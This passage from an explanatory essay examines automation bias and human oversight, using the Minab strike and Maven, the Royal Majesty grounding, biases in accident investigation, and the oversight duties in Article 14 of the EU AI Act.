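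If these accounts are right, the failure had more to do with where the information came from than with reasoning. Maven may have processed the database entry exactly as intended. The staff needed to see the date of the evidence behind the entry and the 2019 note that contradicted it. Several people, including analysts, lawyers and commanders, normally review a target, and the investigators found that those involved had been highly confident that the site was military. If they all relied on the same old entry, their agreement added little evidence beyond one person's judgment.

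The role of AI is harder to judge. Rushed planners using the same database without Maven might have chosen the same target, and the public accounts don't show what the people who approved it could see or what they opened. Officials also blame the compressed schedule and deep cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians. No specialist from those teams reviewed the site. A note in an unconnected system was not accessible to the planners under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, though recent satellite images may have been.

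Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Such a function could have helped at Minab only if it searched newer images or the system that held the analyst's note. It also gives staff another automated judgement to rely on, and they could take the absence of a flag as a sign that someone had checked an old entry.

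### Why accidents are hard to learn from

Accident investigators know the outcome, so hindsight bias makes the important clues look more obvious than they were. About two hours before the Royal Majesty ran aground, a lookout reported a yellow light to the second officer. The buoys the officer expected to pass in the traffic lanes also flashed yellow, so the light was a weaker warning than it now seems, and a much weaker one than the red lights.

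The NTSB thought it reasonable, given what the officer knew at the time, that he did not respond when nearby fishermen tried to radio a cruise ship at the Royal Majesty's true position. That position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, and the call did not sound urgent.

Accidents are also a biased sample, because investigators rarely hear about the errors that people catch. Suppose 1,000 ships lose their satellite signal, and 900 of them have a console display that reports the loss. Officers miss the problem and run aground on 10% of the ships with the display and 40% of those without it. Ships with the display then have 90 groundings and ships without it have 40, so 69% of the accidents happen on ships that have the display. The display cuts the risk of grounding by three quarters, but someone who studied only the accidents might conclude that it was useless.

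The same problem affects any claim that people "had the information and ignored it". That will be true of many accidents even if access to information usually helps people reject wrong advice, because the cases where it helped did not become accidents. Errors with no visible consequences can also go unrecorded. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards.

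The hotline study largely avoids this problem because it includes wrong scores that workers followed as well as those they overrode. But the study was possible only because the county disclosed the fault, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say organisations seldom do. An agency that is open about its mistakes may also be better at training staff to question a score.

Accident reports are most reliable on how a fault spread. Engineers could test the Royal Majesty's receiver and confirm that, with the cable disconnected, it sent estimated positions to the autopilot. But nobody can rerun the voyage with a clearer display to see whether the officers would have turned the ship. Simulator studies can compare how people respond to different displays, though with less at stake.

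### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

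The laboratory experiments with forewarned participants showed that awareness alone is a modest safeguard. Article 14's duties to make anomalies noticeable and output interpretable could do more, depending on how providers meet them. The article does not specifically require systems to show how old their data are or which outputs share a source. A provider could explain a system's reasoning at length and still leave an overseer unable to spot an outdated database entry.

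For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This check will help less if both people look only at the image that caused the software's error. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like the one used before the Minab strike.

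Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
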